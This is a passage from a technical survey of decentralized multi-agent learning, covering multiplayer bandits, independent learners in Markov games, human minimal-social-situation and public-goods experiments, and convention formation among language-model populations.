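In *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, Gan (2026) proved that radios don't need a common seed even if an adversary sets all the rewards in advance. Each channel is again equally good for all radios, and a radio sees only its own reward. *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) had conjectured that regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) under these conditions. Regret in Gan's scheme grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

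The radios share a public table in which each row is a complete random schedule. One radio, the coordinator, privately picks a row and signals its number to the others through its choices of channel. To send later messages, a radio either joins the receiver's channel or stays away. The receiver can infer nothing from a reward of zero, since the channel may be bad, but it can conclude from a positive reward that the sender stayed away. The adversary can block messages by setting rewards to zero, but the radios then have little reward to lose by waiting.

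The table's size grows roughly as T^4.5, so a million rounds would require about 10²⁷ entries. The radios no longer need a common random draw, but they must agree beforehand on this much larger table, which, unlike the draw, can be public.

### What "no communication" covers

Papers on multi-player bandits use the phrase "no communication" for schemes that let very different amounts of information pass between radios.

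| Scheme | Differing values? | What radios learn about each other from collisions | Prior agreement, besides the rule and a common clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical chairs | No | How many there are and which channels they occupy | Length of the learning phase |
| Game of Thrones | Yes | That another radio is exploring or discontent | Lengths of all phases, ε and c |
| SIC-MMAB | No | Their number, ranks and measurements | Number of rounds, code and order of reports |
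| Bubeck and colleagues | No | Nothing | Numbering of radios, map of choices, shared randomness |
| Gan | No | The chosen row, assignments and measurements | Numbering of radios, numbers of radios and rounds, table |

The deliberate collisions in SIC-MMAB and Gan's scheme are effectively messages, because they encode numbers. Radios using musical chairs don't encode numbers this way, but they still infer the size of the group from collisions.

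Radios can interpret many of these collisions only because they share a clock. For example, a collision in round seven identifies another radio's starting channel only if both radios started counting rounds at the same time. Boursier and Perchet conclude that synchronization is basically equivalent to allowing communication.

A common schedule can also prevent a radio that learns quickly from settling on a channel too early and distorting the others' estimates. In *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (2018), a radio that has identified the best channels keeps choosing at random until the others have had time to finish. *Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits* (2026) presents a protocol that "requires no communication between players", but the players start at the same time, know how many players there are and share an upper limit on how sharply rewards can vary between similar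 actions.

### Radios that come, go and sleep

Rosenski and colleagues handled arrivals and departures by restarting musical chairs at set times, which still requires a shared clock. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits*, let radios join and leave without knowing the current round. Coded signals become unreliable here, because a newcomer can cause collisions that look like digits of a message.

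Each radio keeps a list of channels that seem occupied and explores the rest at random. It settles on a channel once that channel is clearly the best one not on its list and has been free for two rounds in a row. A settled radio uses its channel at least every other round, so two such rounds show that no other radio has settled there. Each radio also occasionally tries a channel on its list to check whether the occupant has left.

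Regret is at most of order √(T log T) + (log T)/Δ², where Δ is now the smallest difference in quality between any two channels. The first term comes from checking for departures. The radios still need common time slots, visible collisions, channel values that are the same for every radio, and knowledge of T and of an upper limit on their number, which can't exceed half the number of channels. The version with the guarantee is also cautious about listing a channel as occupied. If T is a million, a radio must first record about 10,000 pairs of consecutive collisions on that channel.

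*Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* (2025) extends a signalling scheme to agents that act at different rates, but each acts at regular intervals, such as every third round. If agents act at random times instead, even finding the best assignment of agents to channels is difficult. Richard, Boursier and Perchet (2023) achieved regret of order √(T log T) for such agents with a central controller in *Constant or logarithmic regret in asynchronous multiplayer bandits*.

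*Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet, 2026) studies radios that are active with different probabilities. Two radios that are each active 10% of the time can benefit from sharing a channel, since exactly one is active 18% of the time, compared with 10% for one radio alone. But if one radio is active half the time, adding another to its channel gains nothing, however rarely the second one is active. Finding the best assignment is NP-hard even for a planner that knows every radio's activity probability and every channel's quality.

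A simple method assigns radios one at a time, each to the channel where it adds the most reward. This achieves at least 1/e (about 37%) of the best possible reward, and at least 61% if it starts with the most active radios. However, someone still has to know every radio's activity level.

### Selfish radios

The best assignment in the example gives radio 1 only its second choice, B. If the radios report their values by colliding, radio 1 can report 0.1 for B instead of its true value of 0.8. The assignment with radio 1 on A then appears to have the higher total value, 1.0 against 0.9, so radio 1 gains 0.1 and radio 2 loses 0.7. Running a welfare-maximizing rule on distorted payoffs is the same manipulation.

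Boursier and Perchet prove that when values can differ arbitrarily, no scheme can both keep regret growing more slowly than T and remove the incentive to deviate, even if collisions are visible. They therefore compare their scheme for selfish radios with a less demanding standard, in which radios take turns choosing their favorite free channel in a random order. In the example, this standard would earn 1.3 per round on average.

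*Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing* (Li and Duan, 2025) assumes that when players collide, one of them, chosen at random, still gets through. Even so, selfish players who plan ahead may earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. They also take at least roughly N times as long to learn the channels as N players who coordinate and communicate. A planner can't fix this by choosing what information to reveal, because players may lie about what they have observed. Li and Duan's solution adds side payments that make honest reports worthwhile, so it requires a central planner and a way for players to send it messages.

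## Theory: learning when actions change the situation

Two radios that collide lose one round and then face the same channels as before, but two robots that push a block off its path have to continue from wherever they left it. The robots are playing a Markov game, in which an agent must judge an action partly by the situations it leads to, and those also depend on what its partners do.

### How a partner's learning spreads through the states

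Suppose agent i's partners keep their policies fixed. The correct values of agent i's actions then satisfy

Qᵢ(x, a) = E[ rᵢ(x, a, b) + γ max Qᵢ(x′, a′) ]

Here x is the state, a is the agent's own action, b is the partners' actions, and x′ is the next state. The partners affect both terms because b changes the reward and the probability of each next state. If a partner changes its behavior in one state, the values also change in every state that leads there, even if the partner acts as before in those states.

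In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019) simulated two agents with shared costs that move between a low-cost state and a high-cost one. In the high-cost state, they can accept a cost of 10 and probably stay there, or both choose the other action, which has a cost of 13 and moves them to the low-cost state with a probability of 95%. But if they fail to coordinate in the low-cost state, they will probably be back in the high-cost one a step later. Whether the extra cost of 3 is worthwhile for an agent therefore depends on how its partner behaves in the low-cost state. The game has four equilibria in which neither agent randomizes, and only one is optimal.

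This example also shows why the mood-based rules don't carry over directly. Agents using those rules compare their latest payoff with a baseline, but here the better policy yields lower payoffs at first. An agent has to follow a policy for many steps before it can tell how good it is, and its partners may change their own policies in the meantime.

Most theorems on this problem assume that every agent sees the full state but not the others' actions. The surface of 270 actuators works this way, since an overhead camera gives every actuator the object's position. Planning for a team is extremely hard when agents have private observations, and letting them all see the state removes the source of that difficulty. But it also requires a prior agreement, because somebody has to install the camera and send every agent the same reading.

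### Holding policies still while learning

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, deal with non-stationarity by having all agents keep their policies fixed for long periods, called exploration phases. Each agent has a baseline policy, which names one action for every state, and follows these steps:

1. During a phase, it takes its baseline action with probability 1 − ρ and a random action otherwise.
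2. It updates its estimates by ordinary Q-learning, with a learning rate that falls as it revisits the same state and action.
3. At the end of the phase, it lists every policy whose actions all come within a small tolerance δ of the best estimate for their state.
4. If its baseline is on the list, it keeps it. If not, it still keeps it with probability λ, and otherwise switches to a random policy from the list.
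5. It resets its estimates and begins the next phase.

During a phase, each agent's partners act at random with a fixed probability and otherwise follow fixed policies. The agent therefore faces a stationary problem, and the convergence proof for a single Q-learner applies even if the agent doesn't know it has partners.

The probability λ is the agent's inertia. Suppose the two robots at the pillar are pulling in opposite directions, the strong one left and the weak one right. Each learns during the phase that it should switch. If both always did, they would swap sides and pull against each other again, possibly forever. With λ = 0.5, half the time exactly one of them switches, and they then agree. If the weak robot switches, they go left and earn 10. If the strong robot switches, they go right, earn 6, and have no reason to change again.

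Arslan and Yüksel's guarantee covers weakly acyclic games. In these games, agents starting from any combination of deterministic policies can reach an equilibrium by switching one at a time, each to a best response that improves on its current policy. Every common-payoff Markov game with finitely many states and actions qualifies, because each switch raises the team's reward and the agents eventually run out of improvements. The theorem also requires that the agents can get from any state to any other, and that ρ and δ are positive but small enough for the game. The agents are then at an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired, if the phases are long enough and enough of them have passed. If the phases lengthen fast enough, the policies converge to an equilibrium with probability 1.

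Babichenko proved that no completely uncoupled rule can do the same in almost all games with a pure equilibrium. The two results are consistent because many of those games are not weakly acyclic.

To test the method, Arslan and Yüksel simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the state is an unreliable signal of whether both agents cooperated in the previous step. If the signal is accurate enough, patient agents have two equilibria. In one, both always defect, and in the other, each cooperates when the signal indicates that both just cooperated. For each phase length, the pair made 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 possible starting points. The last column shows how often their policies matched those of a simulated pair that always knew its exact best responses.

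| Steps per phase | At an equilibrium | Same policies as with exact best responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 69% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

A hundred steps per phase were usually enough to reach an equilibrium. But even with 1,000 steps, errors in the estimates often led the pair to a different equilibrium from the one exact best responses would have reached.

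The agents may choose their own values of ρ, λ and δ, and they may have different actions, but they must all follow the same timetable of phases.

### Searching for the best joint policy

Arslan and Yüksel's theorem still holds if the robots settle on the longer way round the pillar, even though they could get more reward on the other side. Lauer and Riedmiller's optimistic learners are guaranteed to find an optimal joint policy, but only when rewards and transitions are deterministic.

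Yongacoglu and colleagues add an aspiration level to the exploration phases. At the end of each phase, an agent adds up the estimated costs of its baseline policy over all states. It compares this score with its best score from the last W phases, plus a small tolerance. If the new score is good enough, the agent tries a random policy with a small probability γ (not the discount here). Otherwise, it does so with a much larger probability κ.

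The agents forget scores older than W phases because the scores are noisy. An agent that remembered one lucky score forever might never be satisfied again, even with the best policy. But agents that forget may be satisfied with something worse than the optimum if they have not visited it recently, so they must keep experimenting occasionally even when satisfied.

In an idealized version, the agents always know whether their joint policy is optimal. The long-run share of phases they spend at an optimum is then at least

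K / (K + G)

where G is the sum of the agents' values of γ, and K is the product of their values of κ/m, with m the number of policies an agent has. K is a lower limit on the chance that a dissatisfied team finds the optimum in its next phase, and G is an upper limit on the chance that a satisfied team leaves it.

In the game with the cheap and expensive states, each agent has four policies. In one set of simulations, a dissatisfied agent always picked a random policy, so κ was 1 and K was 1/16. The formula comes close to the simulated results:

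| γ for each agent | Lower limit from the formula | Simulated share of phases at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 76% | 78% |
| 0.005 | 86% | 86% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 95% |

The last simulated figure can fall below the limit because real agents have to estimate whether they are doing well.

Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the full method eventually keeps the probability of being at an optimum as close to 1 as desired, if γ is small enough and both W and the phases are long enough. The theorem covers common-payoff games and other games in which all agents strictly prefer the same joint policies. They describe it as the first guarantee of team-optimal play for independent learners in Markov games with random transitions.

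The formula also shows how slow such a search can be. With ten states and four actions, an agent has 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million. Two agents that search at random would need about a trillion phases on average to find a single optimal pair. To guarantee that they spend 90% of phases at the optimum, each satisfied agent could experiment only about once in 20 trillion phases. Dissatisfied agents can switch to best responses instead of searching at random, which may be much faster, but the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes.

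A designer who knows roughly what cost a good team can achieve can fix the aspiration levels in advance. If these levels separate the optimal policies from all the others, the agents can converge to an optimum with probability 1. The designer has then given the agents information about how good the best outcome is, but not about how to reach it.

### Phases that start at different times

A common timetable is a strong assumption for robots from different makers. If one robot changes its policy during another's phase, the second robot's estimates mix data from two environments. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) removes the timetable with a small change to the algorithm, keeping the learning rate constant instead of decreasing it.

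A constant learning rate helps agents forget outdated experience. Suppose an agent has tried an action 1,000 times in some state when its partner changes its policy, and then tries it another 50 times. If the agent weights all its experience equally, the new evidence makes up less than 5% of its estimate. With a constant rate of 0.08, the old estimate's weight falls to 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%.

Inertia also helps agents learn. They often keep their policies even when they would prefer to switch, so there is always some chance that all policies stay fixed long enough for one agent to learn accurately and improve its own.

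Each agent chooses its own phase lengths, as long as they all lie between some T and R times T. The upper limit prevents a fast agent from changing its policy many times during one phase of a slow agent. In a weakly acyclic game, the probability that the agents are at an equilibrium can be made as close to 1 as desired at every sufficiently late step by choosing learning rates that are small enough and a T that is large enough for those rates and for R. The agents still act at the same moments, but they need only common limits on how often they revise their policies, rather than a timetable.

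Yongacoglu and colleagues tested this on a two-state game in which two agents should choose the same action in the low-penalty state and different actions in the high-penalty state. Each agent's phases lasted a random number of steps between 5,000 and 15,000, and its inertia was 0.2. Over 500 trials, the share of pairs at an equilibrium rose from 26% at the start to 62% after 10,000 steps and 98.4% after 40,000. An agent typically had about four chances to change its policy in those 40,000 steps.

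The proof guarantees far less, only about a seven-in-a-trillion chance of reaching an equilibrium in this game within two rounds of policy revisions. A bound this low is enough to prove eventual success, but it is almost useless for estimating how long a real team would take.

### Following the gradient

Policy-gradient learners adjust their probabilities a little at a time, so they don't need separate phases for learning and switching. In a common-payoff game, the team's reward never falls if all the agents follow their exact gradients in small enough steps.

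If one agent has fixed partners, sees the full state and keeps visiting every state, policy gradient cannot settle on a poor policy, because any policy that no small change can improve is a best response to those partners. The team is therefore at a Nash equilibrium when every agent has reached such a policy. Etesami (2026) notes in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* that researchers have also proved convergence to equilibria in Markov potential games. In these games, agents may have different rewards, but a single function of the joint policy rises whenever one agent improves its own outcome.

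The equilibrium may not be the best one, even if the game has only one state. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, give an example in which two agents earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. If they choose a with probabilities p and q, their average reward is

J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

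The slope for the first agent is −1 + 3q, and for the second it is −1 + 3p. If both probabilities start below 1/3, both slopes are negative. Each agent therefore chooses a less and less often, which gives the other even less reason to choose it. They end up always choosing b and earn 1 instead of 2.

If the agents take small steps of equal size, they reach the worse outcome whenever p + q starts below 2/3, which is true of 2/9 of all starting points. Unequal learning rates move this boundary. From p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, two equally fast agents both end up at b. But if the first agent learns at a quarter of the second's rate, they both end up at a, because the first is still choosing a often enough when the second responds.

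A single learner that controls both agents avoids the trap because it can adjust the probability of each joint action, and moving probability from (b, b) to (a, a) always raises its reward. Separate agents can't make (a, a) more likely without also changing how often they mismatch.

One remedy is to reward randomness. Zhang and colleagues add a multiple of each policy's entropy to the objective, which prevents the agents from settling on one action too early. In the example, a weight of 0.75 on the entropy is enough to leave only one peak. The agents reach it from any starting point, but there they choose action a only 91% of the time and earn 1.66. Removing the bonus at that point would let them go on to the optimum. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on exploration, a strong enough bonus leads to the global optimum of the modified objective. However, their agents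 can use information from nearby agents, so the theorem does not cover strictly independent learners.

### When an agent can't see the whole state

When agents have private states, a team may stop learning at a point that isn't even an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient can be zero even when one agent would still gain by changing only its own policy.

A lone robot can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it acts in pairs of steps and can't tell the first step from the second. It earns 2 if it goes left both times, 1 if it goes right both times, and nothing otherwise. If it goes left with probability p at each step, it earns 2p² + (1 − p)² on average, which has a slope of 6p − 2. When p starts below 1/3, the slope is negative, so the robot learns to always go right and earns 1. It would earn twice as much by always going left, but any small increase in p from 0 lowers its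 reward.

Q-learning would not solve this robot's problem either. If the robot nearly always goes right, an occasional step to the left usually earns nothing, so its estimates favor going right. The estimate for going left is an accurate average of what the robot earns when it goes left once, but it doesn't predict what the robot would earn if it always went left.

Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel study this kind of mistaken but stable belief in mean-field games, where each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others' states rather than to particular individuals. An agent may see the full state, a summary of the distribution or only its own state, and it treats whatever it sees as the full state. If the others keep their policies fixed, its Q-learning still converges, but possibly to values that average over situations it can't distinguish. At a subjective equilibrium, every agent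 is doing nearly as well as possible according to these learned values. To search for one, each agent keeps its policy if it looks good enough at the end of a phase and otherwise tries others. An agent at a subjective equilibrium has no reason to change its policy, but an outside observer might see a better one, as with the robot that always goes right.

Private states are easier to handle if they evolve independently. In Etesami's model, each agent's state depends only on its own previous state and actions, as with Goldman and Zilberstein's meeting robots, but its rewards may depend on everyone's states and actions. Each agent sees only its own state, actions and rewards, and doesn't know in advance how its actions change its state.

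Etesami's agents learn what share of their time to spend on each combination of state and action. If the others' policies are fixed, an agent's long-run average reward is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the average reward for that combination. This makes the agent's problem linear, so it has no local maximum worse than the global one. The lone robot's reward, by contrast, contained p² because one action affected the value of the next in a way the robot could not see.

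After each step, an agent updates its counts of state changes, estimates which combinations are more rewarding, and shifts its shares slightly. The shares must be achievable, so the agent also keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities, which it revises only when one of its counts has roughly doubled. The agents need no common phases or signals.

With high probability, each agent's average regret against the best fixed policy falls roughly as 1/√T over T steps, so halving the regret takes about four times as many steps. This number depends on the size of each agent's own state space, not on the number of joint states. If ten robots each have 100 possible positions, each robot has 100 states, while the team has 10²⁰ joint states.

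Low regret is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. It implies an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would have gained much by committing to one fixed policy from the beginning. Two robots that always take the longer way round the pillar have no regret, because neither would have earned anything by taking the shorter left route alone.

Etesami proves convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium only under a further condition, variational stability, which makes that equilibrium unique. The game at the pillar has two equilibria, so it can't meet this condition. Only the weaker guarantee therefore applies to teams that have to choose between conventions.

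### What one bit per round adds

Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, extend to Markov games the scheme in which agents broadcast whether they are content. The agents see the full state and their own rewards. While exploring, they choose whole policies at random, and each agent i estimates the long-run value Uᵢ of its current policy and the value of its best response. An agent for which another policy would be better by more than its tolerance always broadcasts "discontent". Otherwise, in the simplest case, it broadcasts "content" with probability

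ξ^(C − Uᵢ)

where ξ is between 0 and 1 and C is an upper limit on the value. As in the mood-based rule, multiplying the agents' probabilities adds their values in the exponent. Joint policies with higher welfare therefore receive unanimous approval more often, and those outside the agents' tolerances never do.

Suppose that at the pillar, going left together is worth 1 to each robot and going right together is worth 0.6. With ξ = 0.01 and C = 1, both robots always approve of going left. Each approves of going right with probability 0.16, so both approve of it only 2.5% of the time. If they try the two sides equally often, they both approve of left about 40 times as often as right. They then commit to the side they both approved more often, as in the earlier scheme.

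The agents can have different tolerances. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0.5 for (A, A) and 0.2 for (B, B), agents with no tolerance approve only of (B, B). If each tolerates a loss of 0.3, they also approve of (A, A), which is chosen because its welfare is higher. The agents can also use different computing methods. One may build a model of its environment while another uses Q-learning. The objective can be the sum of the agents' values, or their product if the designer cares more about fairness.

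Kiremitci and colleagues report that expected regret relative to the best tolerated equilibrium grows at most logarithmically with time, apart from approximation errors that depend on the exploration settings. Independent learners that search for an optimum through exploration phases have no comparable time bound. But the bit doesn't reduce the number of policies to try. Two agents with a million policies each still have a trillion combinations, and random exploration tries any given one only about once in a trillion attempts.

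### Assumptions and results

Every agent in the table also observes its own actions and rewards.

| Method | What else each agent observes | Agreed beforehand, besides the type of rule | What the agents reach | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration phases (Arslan and Yüksel) | Full state | Timetable of phases | An equilibrium in weakly acyclic games | No time bound |
| Phases with aspiration levels (Yongacoglu and colleagues) | Full state | Timetable of phases, aligned interests | An optimal joint policy, with high probability | No time bound |
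| Unsynchronized phases (Yongacoglu and colleagues) | Full state | Limits on phase lengths | An equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, with high probability | No practical time bound |
| Independent policy gradient | Full state | Simultaneous small steps, common reward or potential | An equilibrium, possibly a poor one | Depends on the version |
| Q-learning in mean-field games | Full state, a summary or own state | Timetable of phases | A subjective equilibrium | No time bound |
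| Learning with independent private states (Etesami) | Own state | No common phases or signals | An approximate coarse correlated equilibrium | Average regret of about 1/√T |
| One-bit feedback (Kiremitci and colleagues) | Full state, one bit from every other agent | Rounds, meaning of the bit, ξ and the welfare objective | The best equilibrium within the agents' tolerances | Total regret of about log T, plus approximation errors |

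## Experiments with people and with language models

In a laboratory, an experimenter can withhold from people all the information that the theorems assume agents lack, including the fact that others are taking part.

### Two people who don't know about each other

In 1956, Sidowski, Wyckoff and Tabory seated pairs of college students in separate booths. Each student had two buttons, a counter and a pair of electrodes on one hand. The experimenters told the students to score as many points as possible, and each student believed that nobody else was involved. One button gave a point to the student in the other booth, and the second gave that student a shock. Psychologists call this the minimal social situation.

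| | Person 2 presses "reward" | Person 2 presses "punish" |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 presses "reward" | Both get a reward | Only person 2 gets a reward |
| Person 1 presses "punish" | Only person 1 gets a reward | Neither gets a reward |

The buttons had no such labels. A person's choice doesn't affect their own reward in that round, so nobody can gain by changing alone, and all four combinations of choices are Nash equilibria. Both buttons would be equally good for an independent Q-learner whose partner has fixed habits. Mitropoulos (2000) notes in *Learning under minimal information* that reinforcement learning predicts people's behavior well in many simple repeated games, but does not predict that they will reach mutual reward in this one.

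A cruder rule does predict it: repeat the last choice after a reward and switch after a punishment. Suppose both people follow this rule and press their buttons at the same time.

- If both start with "reward", both repeat it from then on.
- If both start with "punish", both switch, and they reach mutual reward in the next round.
- If one starts with "reward" and the other with "punish", the first person receives a punishment and switches to "punish". The second receives a reward and repeats "punish". Both now receive punishments, so both switch, and they reach mutual reward in round three.

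From any start, they therefore need at most two more rounds.

The rule fails if they take turns. Suppose person 1 rewards and person 2 then punishes. Person 1 switches to "punish", so person 2 switches to "reward". Having received a reward, person 1 repeats "punish", so person 2 switches back to "punish". Person 1 then switches to "reward", person 2 repeats "punish", and the cycle starts again.

Switching less reliably after a punishment would not help people who take turns. A person taking turns switches to "reward" only after being punished, so the partner's latest choice was "punish". The partner then receives a reward and repeats "punish". So unless both happen to start with "reward", they can reach mutual reward only if one of them abandons a choice that was just rewarded. When both press at once, they can both switch to "reward" in the same round. The rule therefore works only if their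 choices are synchronized, as the experimenter ensured in the laboratory.

In 1962, Kelley, Thibaut, Radloff and Mundy compared pairs who moved simultaneously with pairs who alternated. Among pairs who knew nothing about each other, those who moved simultaneously did better, as Siegel (1976) reports in *Development of Cooperation Between Children in the Minimal Social Situation*. The delay in feedback caused by alternating doesn't explain the difference, because simultaneous pairs with an equal delay learned as fast as other simultaneous pairs. Pairs who knew how they affected each other solved the problem as often when they alternated as when they moved simultaneously, but took longer.

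### How real pairs did

In the first experiment, students who received strong shocks gave each other points on about 65% of presses by the end of the session. Those who received weak shocks did not learn. Most later experimenters replaced the shocks with lost points. *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) describes a typical result as about 75% rewarding choices after 200 rounds, with a few pairs settling permanently on mutual reward. In two comparable conditions of Kelley's experiment, 11 of 30 pairs and 12 of 22 pairs solved the problem. In a later experiment that presented the task as predicting which light would come on, only 3 of 20 pairs did.

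All of these results fall far short of mutual reward by round three. Colman and colleagues ran a computerized version with real money to find out how people depart from the rule. Each participant pressed J or K 200 times and received either 5 pence or nothing each time. Random delays before each result kept participants from guessing that the computer was waiting for someone else, and afterward they all still believed they had been working alone.

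The ten pairs learned slowly. A standard test showed no significant change over time, but a more sensitive analysis of the full sequence of rounds showed a steady rise in rewarding choices. In the last 50 rounds, according to the proportions that Colman and colleagues report, participants followed the first half of the rule fairly well, repeating their choice more than 80% of the time after a payment. They followed the second half no more often than chance, switching only about half the time after receiving nothing.

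Siegel tried the situation on 19 pairs of children in the first three grades of school. Ten pairs learned to reward each other without help. At first the children followed the rule about half the time, and this did not increase significantly in later sessions, so those who succeeded may not have been following it. Siegel then told both children in five of the pairs that had failed to learn independently what the rule was, and four of these pairs cooperated immediately, though the number of pairs is small.

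Telling people only that they have a partner has less consistent effects. Sidowski found in 1957 that it made no difference. Kelley and his colleagues, who gave a fuller explanation, found a clear benefit. In Colman and colleagues' experiments, five pairs who knew their computers were linked did slightly worse than the pairs who didn't know, perhaps because the information gave them more false theories to test.

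### Groups of three, four and six

In larger groups, the experimenters usually arranged the participants in a ring, so that each person rewarded or punished the next. Simple arithmetic shows what the rule would do. Write 0 for "reward" and 1 for "punish", and let xᵢ be person i's choice. Person i repeats it if the previous person in the ring chose 0 and switches if that person chose 1, so the next choice is

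xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁, with even sums counting as 0 and odd sums as 1

One round later, the choice is xᵢ + 2xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₋₂, which reduces to xᵢ + xᵢ₋₂ because the middle term is always even. Two rounds after that, the same cancellation leaves xᵢ + xᵢ₋₄. In a ring of four, counting back four places leads to the same person, so the sum is 2xᵢ, which is even, and everyone chooses "reward" after at most four further rounds. The argument works for groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

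In a ring of three, each person's choice enters two of the next round's sums, so the number of people choosing "punish" is even from the second round on. If the first choices are mixed, exactly two people punish in every later round, and the group never reaches mutual reward. Coleman, Colman and Thomas proved in 1990 that odd-sized groups reach mutual reward only if all members start with the same choice, which has a probability of 1/4 for three people. In a group of six, only 4 of the 64 possible starts lead to mutual reward.

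People did not follow this pattern. Kelley and his colleagues tested 28 groups of three and 14 groups of four, and the share of rewarding choices stayed near 50% for both sizes. Smith and Murdoch reported in 1970 that 11 of 32 groups of three solved the problem but none of 32 groups of four did, the reverse of what the rule predicts. Colman and colleagues tested five groups each of three, four and six people and found no learning at any size.

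People switch only half the time after a bad result, which would explain why groups of four have trouble reaching mutual reward. If everyone in a group is punishing, all of them must switch at once to reach mutual reward in the next round. The probability of this is 1/4 for two people and 1/16 for four. Colman and colleagues add that in a pair, a person who rewards the other can be rewarded directly in return, whereas in a larger ring the effect has to pass through other people, who must also choose correctly.

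Powers, Riddle and Phillips found a version that groups of three could solve. Each person's button now affected both of the others. When participants could receive a reward from one partner and a punishment from the other in the same round, none of six groups succeeded. The experimenters then gave points only when all three choices agreed, and showed everyone a red light when they didn't. All six groups tested this way succeeded. Because every member received the same result at the same time, the situation had in effect become a common-payoff game.

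### Learning inside a black box

Economists have studied a similar kind of ignorance with more actions and larger payments. Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in a black box*, analyze the choices of 236 people in a public-goods game. In each of 20 rounds, a participant receives 40 coins and contributes any number of them to a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by a rate of return e and divide it equally among a group of four. Participant i, who contributes cᵢ, earns

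(e/4) × (total contributions of the group) + 40 − cᵢ

The computer formed new groups at random every round. In the "black box" condition, participants saw only their own contributions and earnings. The instructions described a partly random mathematical function that turned an input of coins into an output, and neither mentioned other people nor ruled them out. In other conditions, participants knew the rules and saw the others' contributions, and in some cases their earnings too.

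The rate of return was either 1.6 or 6.4. The first column of payoffs below shows what a participant gains by contributing one more coin, whatever the others do.

| Rate of return | Own gain per coin contributed | Earnings if nobody contributes | Earnings if everyone contributes 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | −0.6 | 40 | 64 |
| 6.4 | +0.6 | 40 | 256 |

With the low return, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, even though everyone would be better off if all contributed everything. With the high return, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute all 40 coins, which is also best for the group. *Learning in a Black Box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2013), an earlier working paper on these experiments, reports that participants approached the equilibrium about as fast without any information about the game as with full information. Even when participants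 never saw the rate of return, their contributions drifted toward zero when it was low and toward 40 when it was high.

To find out how they did this, Nax and colleagues looked for five habits that theorists had built into learning rules such as Young's trial-and-error rule. They found all five in the sessions that began with the black box:

- People changed their contribution more often after their earnings fell. A fall lowered the chance of repeating a contribution by about 12 percentage points.
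- Their changes varied more after a fall.
- Their changes were also larger after a fall.
- If a change lowered their earnings, they tended to go back to the previous contribution.
- If raising or lowering the contribution paid off, they tended to move further in the same direction.

People reacted this way even when they had not caused the fall in their earnings. When a participant contributed the same amount twice and earned less the second time because somebody else had changed their contribution, the participant was about 13 percentage points more likely to try a different amount than after a rise in earnings. In the mood-based rules, the same reaction spreads discontent from one agent to the next.

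The experiment provides good evidence that people can learn from their own payoffs, and that something like the theorists' rules describes how they do it. It provides less evidence about cooperation. With the low return, participants learned to stop cooperating, as independent learners should when their interests conflict with the group's. With the high return, each coin pays for itself whatever the others do, so nobody has to coordinate. Neither version contains a shadowed equilibrium or a choice between conventions. The habits also appeared when participants had full information, which makes ordinary public-goods experiments harder to interpret. Someone who contributes less each round may be punishing selfish partners or may simply be learning what earns more. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, favor the second explanation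 based on 237 public-goods games.

### Conventions among language models

A large language model can take a participant's place in such experiments. Its parameters stay fixed during the game, but a record of past rounds in its prompt can change what it does next. It therefore learns from the prompt, without a programmed rule for updating estimates.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used this kind of learning to study how conventions form. In each simulation, 24 copies of one model played in randomly chosen pairs. Each member of a pair picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt contained the payoff rules and a record of its last five rounds: its own choice, its partner's choice, the result and its score. The prompt described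 a game between two players and did not mention a population or changing partners.

The agents could send no messages apart from their choices, but they saw each partner's choice after the round, so they were not independent learners in the strict sense. With each of the four models tested, the whole population settled on a single letter. This happened within 15 rounds of play across the population for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took longer for Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

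In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents nearly followed the rule from the minimal social situation after one round. They repeated their choice 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. If two of these agents played only each other, both would switch after a mismatch about 95% of the time (0.973²) and so mismatch again.

After a second mismatch, both copies are more likely to pick M than Q. An agent that played M and then Q picks M next with a probability of 85%, and its partner, which played Q and then M, does so with a probability of 55%. They therefore match 53% of the time, and nearly nine in ten of those matches are on M. In the first round, the model had shown no significant preference for either letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, because it appears only once agents have a history of play.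 Its direction and strength vary between models.

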